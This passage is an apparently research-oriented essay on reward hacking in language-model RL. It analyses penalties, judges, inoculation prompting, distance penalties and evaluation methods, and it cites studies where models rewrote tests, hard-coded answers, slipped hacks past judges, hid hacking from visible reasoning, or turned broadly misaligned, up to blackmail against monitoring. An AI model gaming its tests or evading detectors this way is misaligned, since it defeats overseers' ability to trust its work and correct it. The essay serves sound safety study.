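Without penalties, the policy settles on the first hack. With a penalty of 0.05, it stays there and earns 1.95 points. Any penalty above 0.1 moves it to the second hack, which earns 1.9. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 20 makes no difference, because the policy no longer produces the penalised hack. The break-even weight for the first hack is 1.0, but even a weight of 100 doesn't lead to honest work. The break-even formula compares one hack with honest work and leaves out the other nine hacks.

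The table shows what happens as the designers add hacks to the list, starting with the most profitable, and set each penalty large enough to rule that hack out.

| Hacks on the list | Best remaining behaviour | Its reward | Honest share under a distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hack 1 | 2.0 | 0.003% |
| 1 | Hack 2 | 1.9 | 0.008% |
| 5 | Hack 6 | 1.5 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Hack 10 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 10 | Honest work | 1.0 | 100% |

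The last column allows for a policy that doesn't always choose the best behaviour. Under the usual penalty on distance from the initial model, the best policy gives each behaviour a share proportional to

(its share in the initial model) × e^(reward/β),

where β is the weight on distance. The column assumes that β is 0.1 and that the initial model tries all eleven behaviours equally often. Even with nine of the ten hacks on the list, 73% of rollouts are still hacks.

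Patching therefore succeeds only when the list includes every hack that earns more than honest work and the deductions are large enough. If all ten hacks lose 0.5 points, the first still earns the most, at 1.5. Progress is hard to judge because each patch eliminates the hack it targets. Designers who count only the hacks on their list would record nine successes in a row while the policy kept hacking.

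Fewer hacks are worth penalising when honest work scores higher, as it does on easier exercises. When honest work scores 1.55 points, only five hacks are still worth penalising.

### Nearest unblocked strategies

The general form of this argument comes from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. If an AI's best option is X and its designers penalise X, Yudkowsky expects its next-best option to be the behaviour most similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover.

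In his example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, then to drugs that nobody has invented yet, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty seems to work until the AI discovers new options. Eventually it is too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

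Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which he expects this pattern.

- **The system searches for whatever scores well.** The AI in the story makes plans, but the condition also covers other kinds of search. Reinforcement learning meets it even if the policy plans nothing, since the optimiser reinforces whichever sampled rollouts score best.
- **The designers can't list all the relevant alternatives.** They could in noughts and crosses, where no other square works almost like the centre. They can't for text or computer programs.
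- **The designers can't state exactly what they value.** A chess program needs no patches against bad moves, because its designers can define checkmate. Programming exercises with a complete and tamper-proof set of tests would come close to this.

Training with a penalty on a faulty proxy usually meets all three conditions, so substitution is reasonable to expect, though how much will occur is uncertain. Baldo and colleagues measured higher quality with penalties, which would be hard to explain if an equally bad habit had replaced every penalised one. Some substitution may still have occurred. Their five overlapping penalties for unrequested explanations could mean that the habit kept returning in a new form, or only that the penalty writer kept renaming it.

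A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul replied that reasonable people wouldn't build a system that maximises something explicit and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach looks "totally doomed". Developers now do roughly this with language models, but they limit the search by stopping after a few hundred steps, so their results don't refute an argument about much more capable systems.

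Yudkowsky concludes that designers should let an AI act only within categories they have approved, instead of excluding bad categories one at a time. That rule is hard to apply to a model that writes counselling replies, because nobody can list the good replies. Keeping the policy close to its initial model is a loose substitute, since it discourages unfamiliar behaviour without anyone having to describe it.

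### The Eurisko tournaments

People cite Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, as one real case that supports the argument. *Nature of Heuristics III* describes how it designed fleets for *Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game with more than 100 pages of rules. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. Most rivals entered about 20 large ships, each with one enormous weapon, while Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

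The fleet also exploited gaps in the rules. One ship was so small and agile that ordinary enemy weapons could not hit it. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would effectively start again. Lenat describes another gap in the companion paper. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, which changed places with moderately damaged front-line ships.

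The organisers then changed the rules to prohibit repairs and make changing places slower. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility. Eurisko's new fleet won the 1982 tournament.

In the example with ten hacks, the list of possible hacks never grows, but the tournament shows that a patch can create new ones. Something similar can happen in training. Wong and colleagues' penalty for overly simple biographies still allowed absurdly complicated ones, and Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model seems to have started overrating brevity.

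The case gives less support to the word "nearest". Most ships in the 1981 fleet were slow and heavily armoured, whereas most in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. Both fleets lacked large weapons, and both reflected a rule of thumb that Eurisko had derived from its simulated battles, which favoured designs close to an extreme but not quite at it. A detector built to recognise small variations on the 1981 fleet would have missed the 1982 fleet. The outcome in the example with ten hacks likewise depends on which remaining behaviour earns most, not on similarity. Similarity probably does matter in reinforcement learning, because a policy that has been producing one hack is more likely to sample close variants of it than something unrelated.

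Lenat also guided Eurisko's search. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he reviewed its work, removed rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credits the program with all the innovative designs but gives himself about 60% of the overall credit and Eurisko 40%. The forum discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* includes a suspicion that even this overstates the program's part. Lenat knew which of the game's rules had changed when he guided the second search, so the case is weak evidence about an optimiser that receives only a number.

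### Learning from patches

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, by Stuart Armstrong, proposes a way to avoid endless patching. Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. He suggests that the robot should learn from these patches that it shouldn't break vases of any colour. He also asks whether a system could infer from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it shouldn't imprison small children. He sees a risk that the system would only learn to manipulate the people writing the patches. In a later comment, evidently his own, he says that he no longer really agrees with the post.

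One argument for the idea in the comments is that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases only. An objection, also in the comments, is that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be the simplest account of what earns reward.

Ordinary penalty training can also undo its own useful generalisation. Suppose that deductions for breaking white vases make the policy more careful with all vases. It still breaks a blue one now and then because it is working fast, and it receives the full reward for a quick job. The update reinforces that rollout. Over time, the policy learns from the proxy reward that breaking blue vases carries no penalty, and it stops being careful with them. The general caution can last only if the policy avoids breaking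 vases so reliably that it hardly ever samples a rollout in which a blue one breaks.

Armstrong's idea is therefore easier to apply to the penalty writer or the detector than to the policy. A person or a language model can look at broken white and blue vases and write a penalty for "breaks a vase". That penalty covers the red vase before the policy has broken one, so no reward for breaking it remains to undo what the policy has learned. Dynalize did this with short stories when its penalty writer targeted inflated, cosmic plots rather than the word "galactic".

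### Faults that depend on context or frequency

A general description is harder to write for a word that is a tic in one answer and apt in another, as "frog" could be in OpenAI's goblin audit. A word match deducts the same amount in both cases, but it can still be useful. Suppose the reward model gives every answer containing "goblin" 0.3 points too many. If the question is about folklore and the word improves the answer, the reward model adds another 0.5 points for the improvement.

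| Penalty for "goblin" | Net gain from an irrelevant goblin | Net gain from a relevant goblin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

A penalty between 0.3 and 0.8 removes the tic and keeps the apt use, because the reward model already gives extra reward for relevance and the penalty only has to cancel a constant error. If the reward model gave 0.3 points for both uses and nothing extra for relevance, no penalty weight could remove the tic without also removing the apt use. A judge that reads the question as well as the answer could tell the two apart.

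The policy could also substitute another word for the penalised one. The easiest way to avoid a penalty on "goblin" in a playful metaphor may be to write "troll". A judge asked to flag irrelevant creatures would cover both words, but the policy could still switch to an irrelevant vegetable.

A harder problem is that some features are faults only when they appear too often. If "Okay" is fine in one reply out of twenty but irritating when it appears in most of them, no single reply is at fault, so even a perfect judge that reads one reply at a time has nothing to flag.

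This limit applies to any score that looks at one reply at a time. Suppose the policy opens a random share q of its replies with "Okay". If replies without the word earn A points on average and replies with it earn B, penalties included, the policy's average reward is

(1 − q)·A + q·B.

This is a straight line in q. It is highest at q = 0 if A is larger and at q = 1 if B is larger. If A and B are equal, every value of q gives the same result. No penalty can therefore make q = 0.05 better than both q = 0 and q = 1.

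In practice, the excess reward for "Okay" may vary between prompts, and a fixed penalty can then produce an intermediate rate of use. If the excess is spread evenly between 0 and 1 point, a penalty of 0.95 leaves the word on 5% of prompts. These are the prompts where the excess is largest, and the policy would use the word on them every time, so a user whose questions resembled them would see it constantly.

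A better solution is to make the deduction depend on other replies. If q is the share of current rollouts that open with "Okay", the procedure could subtract 6q points from each of them. If the opening earns an undeserved 0.3 points, it still increases the reward when q is below 5% and reduces it when q is above 5%, so the rate should settle near 5%. The judge only needs to recognise the word, and the training program counts how often it appears. A Lagrange multiplier with a 5% limit also responds to the overall rate, but it tends to swing between extremes when every reply gains the same amount from the habit.

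Both rules control the average over a batch, so they can't stop the policy from putting all its permitted uses into one conversation. Preventing that would require a penalty on repetition within a conversation.

### Penalising a description

The best answer to the example with ten hacks is a judge that applies a description in words. The description "the answer interferes with its own tests" could cover all ten, including hacks that nobody has seen yet. Suppose the judge catches 90% of each kind of hack and never flags honest work. A penalty of 1.2 then lowers a hack's score by 1.08 points on average. The first hack falls to 0.92, below the 1.0 for honest work, and the others score even lower.

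The optimiser still receives no reason for any deduction, but many deductions together can form a pattern. If irrelevant mentions of goblins lose points and relevant ones don't, the policy can learn to respond to relevance. The missing reasons therefore limit what the optimiser can learn from a whole training run much less than what it can learn from one deduction.

The description works only as well as the judge applies it. If the judge catches the sixth hack just 20% of the time, the penalty of 1.2 lowers that hack's average reward from 1.5 to 1.26, and the hack becomes the best behaviour available. Removing that advantage would take a penalty above 2.5. If the judge never catches the hack, no penalty is enough. The hacks that the judge tends to miss are new gaps, and the designers don't know which ones they are.

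The Qwen3 235B judge worked from a general description of this kind, and most runs against it still ended in hacking. To find out why, Wong and colleagues used a language model to look for features that helped hacks get past the judge. They compared how often those features appeared with and without the judge in training.

| Feature of the hacked answer | Share of hacks, no detector | Share of hacks, trained against the judge |
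|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% |
| Printed test cases with labels | 5% | 21% |
| Tests described as explicit examples | 4% | 11% |
| Printed message that all tests passed | 0% | 2% |

The policy kept rewriting the test function but changed features that affected how innocent the rewriting looked. Hacks with these features were slightly more likely to get past the judge, but each feature's correlation with the judge's accuracy on hacks was very weak, between −0.03 and −0.04, so no single feature explains why the judge failed. Penalising explanations after the code would probably have helped little.

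A description can still be enough, as it was for the improved judge in the biography task. Designers can't be sure of this beforehand, because it depends on how well the judge handles answers the policy hasn't yet learned to write.

### The same reward under a different prompt

The policy may also represent what a behaviour means, because it was trained on much human writing about cheating, tests and rules. If so, what it learns from a reward may depend on the context as well as the reward's value. *Inoculation prompting* relies on this possibility. Developers leave the reward for the hack unchanged, but add an instruction to the training prompt that requests or permits the hack. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

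Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers and receives no reward. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by returning the expected value and failed on other inputs. The inoculated version was trained on the same programs, but with prompts that asked for code that would pass only that test. Given ordinary prompts after training, it hacked less and solved more problems than the version trained without that instruction. Two of the four instructions they tried produced a model that solved more problems than the original model, although every training example was a hack.

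Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit depended on what the instruction said, not merely on using different prompts in training and testing. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour in the original model also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This may be because training has less to change in the model's general behaviour when the prompt already makes a hack likely. The method was also fragile. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" removed much of the effect.

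In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. They wanted to reproduce a result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to hack programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly, for example by sabotaging safety research. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable had largely prevented this.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. The prompt gave hints about the available hacks. For the inoculated runs, it also said the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Afterwards, they averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would blackmail someone to prevent monitoring or frame a colleague for a legal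 violation.

Models that learned to hack without the extra instruction had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 in individual runs. The inoculated models, which were trained with the instruction, also learned to hack, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never hacked. The scoring program rewarded a hack equally with and without the instruction, so the difference in misalignment came from the prompt.

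This is good evidence that a policy can learn more from a reward than which surface features raise it, but it comes from one model and one environment. Golechha and colleagues (2026), whose misalignment tests Jose and Stastny partly reused, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they trained.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that hacking was acceptable. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking more favourably, even under hostile questioning, and approved more of its own hacks. Reinforcement learning still made it misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than those of the models that had learned to hack without the documents. A model's stated view of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what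 it will learn from being rewarded for it.

### What remains after inoculation

Inoculation can leave the behaviour in the model and tie it to the prompt. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, two Qwen models hacked in nearly 100% of rollouts while an added sentence was in the prompt, and almost never after it was removed. The sentence was only a statement that the test would pass perfectly if the model did the task without errors. It contained no request to tamper, so the models may have responded more to its presence than to its meaning.

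In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) measured what happens when a user types the instruction used in training back in. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on programs that hard-coded the expected answers. One version used an English instruction as its inoculation prompt. The other used a new token that they had trained to stand for the bad behaviour and removed before testing. They also trained both versions on clean examples, which presumably account for part of the improvement.

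| Training | Hard-coding without the instruction | Hard-coding with the English instruction or a close variant |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 31.5% |
| No inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| English instruction | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Removed token | 4.4% | 29.7% |

The English instruction made hard-coding rare by default but easy to bring back. With the token removed, the model responded to the instruction about as much as it had before training. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour behind an input that users can't type, rather than deleting it. The method worked less well on Gemma, which hard-coded 73.7% of the time with the instruction, and failed in their tests on flattery and harassment.

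A prompt can bring a behaviour back even if it means something different from the original instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with a prompt describing the model as evil. After training, the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment, as could its opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating an inoculation prompt often still triggered the bad behaviour, though the size of the effect varied widely.

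*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Qwen2.5 models, prompts brought a behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state like the one produced by the training prompt. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding is a correlation and covers only two behaviours. It suggests that the policy represents the context of a reward, but groups contexts in its own way, which the designers can't infer from the wording.

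Another drawback of inoculation in reinforcement learning is that the policy may find hacks sooner, because it produces its rollouts under a prompt that permits hacking. *Recontextualisation*, a method from Azarbal and colleagues (2025), uses two prompts to address this. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the policy answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and the update then treats those answers as responses to a prompt that permits it. Fewer rollouts should contain hacks, and any hack that earns a high reward becomes more likely mainly under the permissive prompt.

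Neither method changes the proxy reward. In the example with ten hacks, the first hack would still score 2.0 points and honest work 1.0, so training would continue to reinforce whichever hacks the policy sampled. The advantage over a list of penalties is that one instruction to do whatever passes the tests could cover all ten hacks, including those that no detector catches. But the designers then rely on the policy using those hacks only under the training prompt, and a user's prompt can resemble that prompt in ways nobody intended.

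## Testing whether a penalty worked and comparing it with other remedies

Penalties and inoculation can both fail without any sign in the training curves. The penalised reward can rise and the detector can flag fewer rollouts while the policy keeps hacking. Developers need measurements from outside training and several comparison runs to find out what happened.

### A test procedure

The most important measurement is how well the model achieves the intended goal, judged by something that wasn't used in training, such as hidden tests or human ratings. Without it, developers may see fewer detected hacks and conclude that the model is hacking less, when the detector is actually missing a larger share of the hacks.

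*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the training record alone can't show whether highly rewarded outputs are hacks. If two cases differ only in whether some of these outputs are hacks, and the grader gives those outputs the same reward in both, training produces the same record. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same result in both cases, so it either raises a false alarm in one or misses the hacks in the other. Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help, because its detection rate in one case still equals its false-alarm rate in the other. Distinguishing the cases requires outside information about which outputs are hacks.

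The denominator of a hacking rate also matters. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on standard programming benchmarks, they counted hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. If they had divided by all solutions, a model that failed every test would have had a hacking rate of zero and seemed honest when it was only incompetent. They also didn't count every program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones as a hack, since an ordinary bug can have the same result.

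Three comparisons help to interpret the result:

- **The model before training.** A penalised model may hardly ever hack because it has learned hardly anything. This comparison prevents developers from counting that as a success.
- **A run with the loophole closed.** This gives an idea of how much the model could have learned from the same exercises. Without it, developers may blame the penalty for exercises that were too hard, or mistake a small gain for a full recovery.
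- **A run with the loophole open and no penalty.** Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues first trained on their puzzles never learned to hack. A penalty on any of those six would have seemed to work perfectly.

Each condition needs several random seeds, because an unreliable penalty can still prevent hacking in a single run by chance. If hacking occurs in 30% of runs under some penalty, the chance of seeing none is about a third with three runs but only 3% with ten.

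A penalty may stop one hack while the policy adopts another that isn't on the original list of features, so someone has to search the final outputs for new hacks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two monitors with fixed instructions that read the policy's reasoning, one of which also received the proxy score. Each missed three of six controlled hacking runs. An open-ended comparison, in which a language model describes what changed between outputs from the start and end of a run, seems more promising.

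Developers also need to count the honest outputs that lost points. Otherwise, they may conclude that the model can't learn a task when the penalty is preventing it from learning. As a penalty reduces hacking, a larger share of its deductions falls on honest work. If it catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts, about 68% of flagged rollouts are honest when the policy hacks 5% of the time, and 92% are honest when it hacks 1% of the time.

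### Steering RL Training

Wong, Engels and Nanda followed much of this procedure in *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 benchmark that preceded their study of detectors. The benchmark used Qwen3-4B and the run_tests() loophole, with 992 training exercises, 113 test exercises and 200 training steps. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without an intervention, it found the loophole in every run, after about 80 to 100 steps.

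Each condition had three seeds. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested the trained models with the loophole open, to measure hacking, and with it closed, to measure programming ability. In the tests, they drew the evaluation function's name from a list of ten, in case the models had merely memorised "run_tests".

The models trained without an intervention hacked in about 79% of their test answers. In another 14%, they solved the exercise but redefined the evaluation function anyway. The hacking rate is therefore about 79% or 93%, depending on whether these attempts count.

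The penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for a correct program. With perfect labels, it kept hacking near zero, and screening kept it to 0.9%. Less accurate detectors gave mixed results:

- With 10% of the labels flipped at random, one of three penalty runs ended in hacking. The average hacking rate was 15%, which describes none of the runs well, because most runs in the benchmark either stayed clean or reached 40–60%.
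- A probe was right about only 80% of rollouts during training, but none of the three penalty runs hacked. One of the three screening runs did.
- A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 85–95% of hacks but was right only about half the time. As a penalty it still gave protection. With screening, two of three runs hacked. Both methods cost the model much of what it would otherwise have learned.

Across five detectors with three seeds each, hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time, so the benchmark is only weak evidence that penalties suppress hacking better than screening. The probe's three clean runs are also too few to show that it beats random labels that are 90% accurate.

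The evidence about learning is a little stronger. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the exercises than models trained with a penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false positive under screening removes a useful example, but under a penalty it can also teach the policy to avoid correct code.

In one failed screening run with the judge, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made many mistakes. It then screened out nearly everything, and the few hacks it missed dominated the update. In the failed penalty run with 90% accurate labels, the average hack still received a higher reward than an honest failure. Wong, Engels and Nanda calculate that a penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have reversed this.

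Inoculation gave modest and inconsistent protection. Some models rarely hacked once the permissive instruction was removed, while others kept hacking almost as often. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming ability the most.

With perfect labels, both penalties and screening produced models that programmed better than those trained with the loophole closed. This looks too good, because penalty runs and closed-loophole runs reward almost every rollout alike. A penalised hack earns 0.5 points, the same as a failed program when the loophole is closed. A slight difference in prompts may explain the gap, since only the open-loophole version mentioned the evaluation function. The gap could also be due to chance. The significance test averaged the three seeds and compared exercises, so it didn't account for variation between training runs.

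The detectors also had information about the hack that real ones may lack. The probe was trained on hacked answers from the same environment, and the judge's instructions gave overwriting the evaluation function as an example. Wong and colleagues later ran ten seeds for twice as many steps, using detectors without this information, and most penalised runs ended in hacking.

### Countdown-Code

Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles from Khalifa and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because a program can check every answer exactly. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test. It can find a valid expression, or it can change the target or rewrite the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle.

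With a flat penalty p, a hack earns 1 − p, a correct answer 1 and a failure 0. Leaving aside a small reward for formatting, the penalised score is

(1 − p) × proxy reward + p × true reward.

The penalty therefore mixes some of the true reward into the proxy, and at p = 1 the policy would train on the true reward. Khalifa and colleagues tried p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At these values, honest attempts get more reward than hacks on average only if the model solves more than 75%, 50% or 25% of the puzzles, respectively. On a puzzle the model can't solve, a hack still gets more reward on average than an honest attempt at all three values.

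An experiment compared the penalties with three other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to hack after fine-tuning on data containing a few hacks. All the remedies brought hacking below 20%, but their effects on the true reward differed.

| Remedy | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to tamper | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction not to tamper | Settled near 0.40 |
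| Inoculation | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Flat penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing hacks from the fine-tuning data | Reached about 0.78, the highest |

Comparing hacking rates alone would have favoured the instructions, because they suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, even though the strict instruction left a model that solved nothing.

Inoculation was better at stopping hacks outside training here than in *Steering RL Training*. The sentence about passing perfectly, described earlier, was only the end of the instruction. In the full instruction, the models were also told that they could override the checking function, so they did receive a description of the hack.

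The penalties also reduced hacking on other programming tasks. As the penalty increased, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on a set of LeetCode problems. But the rate on HumanEval before this training was 0.03, so the penalised model still hacked about five times as often as the original. These rates are also rough, because the judge that produced them, GPT-5-nano, disagreed with human annotators on 14% of the HumanEval answers they checked from the model trained without a penalty.

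Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data requires an exact check of each answer, but only once, before reinforcement learning starts. This remedy worked best here because the fine-tuning data had taught the model to hack. It wouldn't have helped the two models that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. In a separate experiment with small models and 2,000 training examples, hacking started later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were, so removing only some of the hacks may still delay hacking.

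The penalty formula uses the true reward, which developers usually don't have. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a simpler check would work in their environment, where a wrong answer can pass only if the model has tampered with a file. A program can detect tampering by comparing the files before and after. This check doesn't catch the hacks on HumanEval, where models wrote solutions that returned the expected values for the visible tests. Those solutions don't change the test file, so detecting them requires hidden tests or a judge, which sometimes makes mistakes.

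### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

A penalty on distance from a trusted policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, needs neither a list of features nor a detector. In place of the reward r(x,y), training uses

r(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, ρ the trusted one and β the weight. If training has made a response 100 times as probable, the logarithm is 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the response loses 0.46 points. The average logarithm over the policy's own responses is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, measured in nats.

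Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this penalty to GPT-2. They wanted to keep its text varied and coherent, and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was valid. Runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, therefore, they adjusted β automatically:

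e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,
β ← β × (1 + 0.1e).

With a target of 8 nats and a current distance of 8.8, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At a distance of 12 nats, e would be 0.5, but the limit caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The limit prevents the sudden jumps that a large step size can cause in a Lagrange multiplier.

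Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty that adapted to the model's distance from the original model rather than to hacking. Allowing a greater distance increased reward but made the text less natural. The penalty didn't stop the summarisation models from copying whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers rewarded copying because they took it as a quick sign of accuracy.

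*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) later made the adjustment finer, applying it to a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It raises, lowers or keeps β for each pair, then uses the batch average as the new starting point.

### What distance penalties cost in learning

A distance penalty discourages whatever was rare in the trusted policy, whether it is a hack or a good solution. The formula for the best policy, which multiplies each behaviour's original share by e^(reward/β), gives an idea of how much the penalty discourages good solutions. Suppose the original model solves one programming exercise in 12% of attempts, roughly its average on the test set in *Steering RL Training*, and never solves a second. On each exercise it hacks in 0.09% of attempts, and a hack or a correct program earns 3 points more than a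 failure.

| β | First exercise: correct | First exercise: hacks | Second exercise: hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 60% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.7% | 100% |

On the first exercise, the hack stays rare at any weight because it earns no more than a correct program and starts out much less common. On the second, there are no correct programs to compete with the hack, so keeping it at 1% requires a weight that also limits the first exercise to 60% correct instead of 99%. That weight would suppress correct solutions just as much on an exercise that the original model solved only 0.09% of the time.

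These figures assume that training can set the probabilities for each exercise separately. In a real model, a hack learned on hard exercises can spread to easy ones. Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their later runs, and hacking still took over unless something else stopped it.

The weights in common use can also be far too small to deter a hack. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on programming tasks where passing the tests earned 4 points. The prompt described the available hacks and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most of the weights. At β = 0.02, a response would have to diverge from the reference model by 200 nats for the penalty to cancel 4 points. Rescaling the rewards, as the GRPO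 family often does, changes that number, but a hack described in the prompt would probably diverge far less.

Golechha and colleagues also noticed a possible side effect. With the higher weight, their 32-billion-parameter model more often worked on the problem honestly in its visible reasoning and then hacked without mentioning it. They are cautious about the cause, but if the penalty is responsible, it kept the reasoning close to the original model's while the behaviour changed, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

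### Distance between the states visited

A policy can stay close to the trusted one in each action and still reach very different states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy gives slightly less at each step. No single dose is unusual, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

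They therefore propose measuring distance between *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of

(new frequency / trusted frequency) − 1

over the states and actions that the new policy visits. A state that the policy visits 1,000 times as often as before contributes 999 to this average, but only 6.9 to the KL average. The χ² penalty is therefore much harder on behaviour that the trusted policy almost never showed.

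The case for χ² rests on a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the trusted policy. With each reward's improvement measured in its own standard deviations,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Suppose the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8 under the trusted policy, and the proxy has improved by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ², which measures how far the new policy has moved from the trusted one, is 1, the true reward has improved by at least 1.1 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen. Designers can estimate r by scoring a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour, without anticipating any hack. The bound guarantees nothing if the new policy does something that the trusted one never does, because χ² is then infinite.

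Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
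| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone, but how much the policy could still learn varied widely. With the χ² penalty, the glucose policy achieved about 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but the pandemic policy achieved only 11%. The best result from any distance penalty in the pandemic simulation was 21%. A good pandemic policy probably has to do things that the trusted policy seldom did.

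Choosing the best weight also required knowing the true reward, which developers would not know. However, the χ² results held up over a wider range of weights than the KL results.

When a chatbot writes a single answer, the whole answer counts as one action, so the distinction between actions and states disappears and only the choice between KL and χ² remains. In a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, the score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with χ² and to 16.81 with KL. The difference between actions and states should matter more for agents that use tools over many steps, where small changes can accumulate as the insulin doses did.

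### When reward errors have heavy tails

A distance penalty relies on policies incurring a large penalty to reach large rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this fails if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the size of the error grows.

Suppose the chance that the trusted policy produces an error above t is 1/t². A new policy makes such responses more common, so that they occur with probability 10/t. Each is worth at least t points, so they add at least 10 points to the average reward. The distance from the trusted policy is roughly

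(10/t) × log[(10/t) / (1/t²)] = (10/t) × log(10t).

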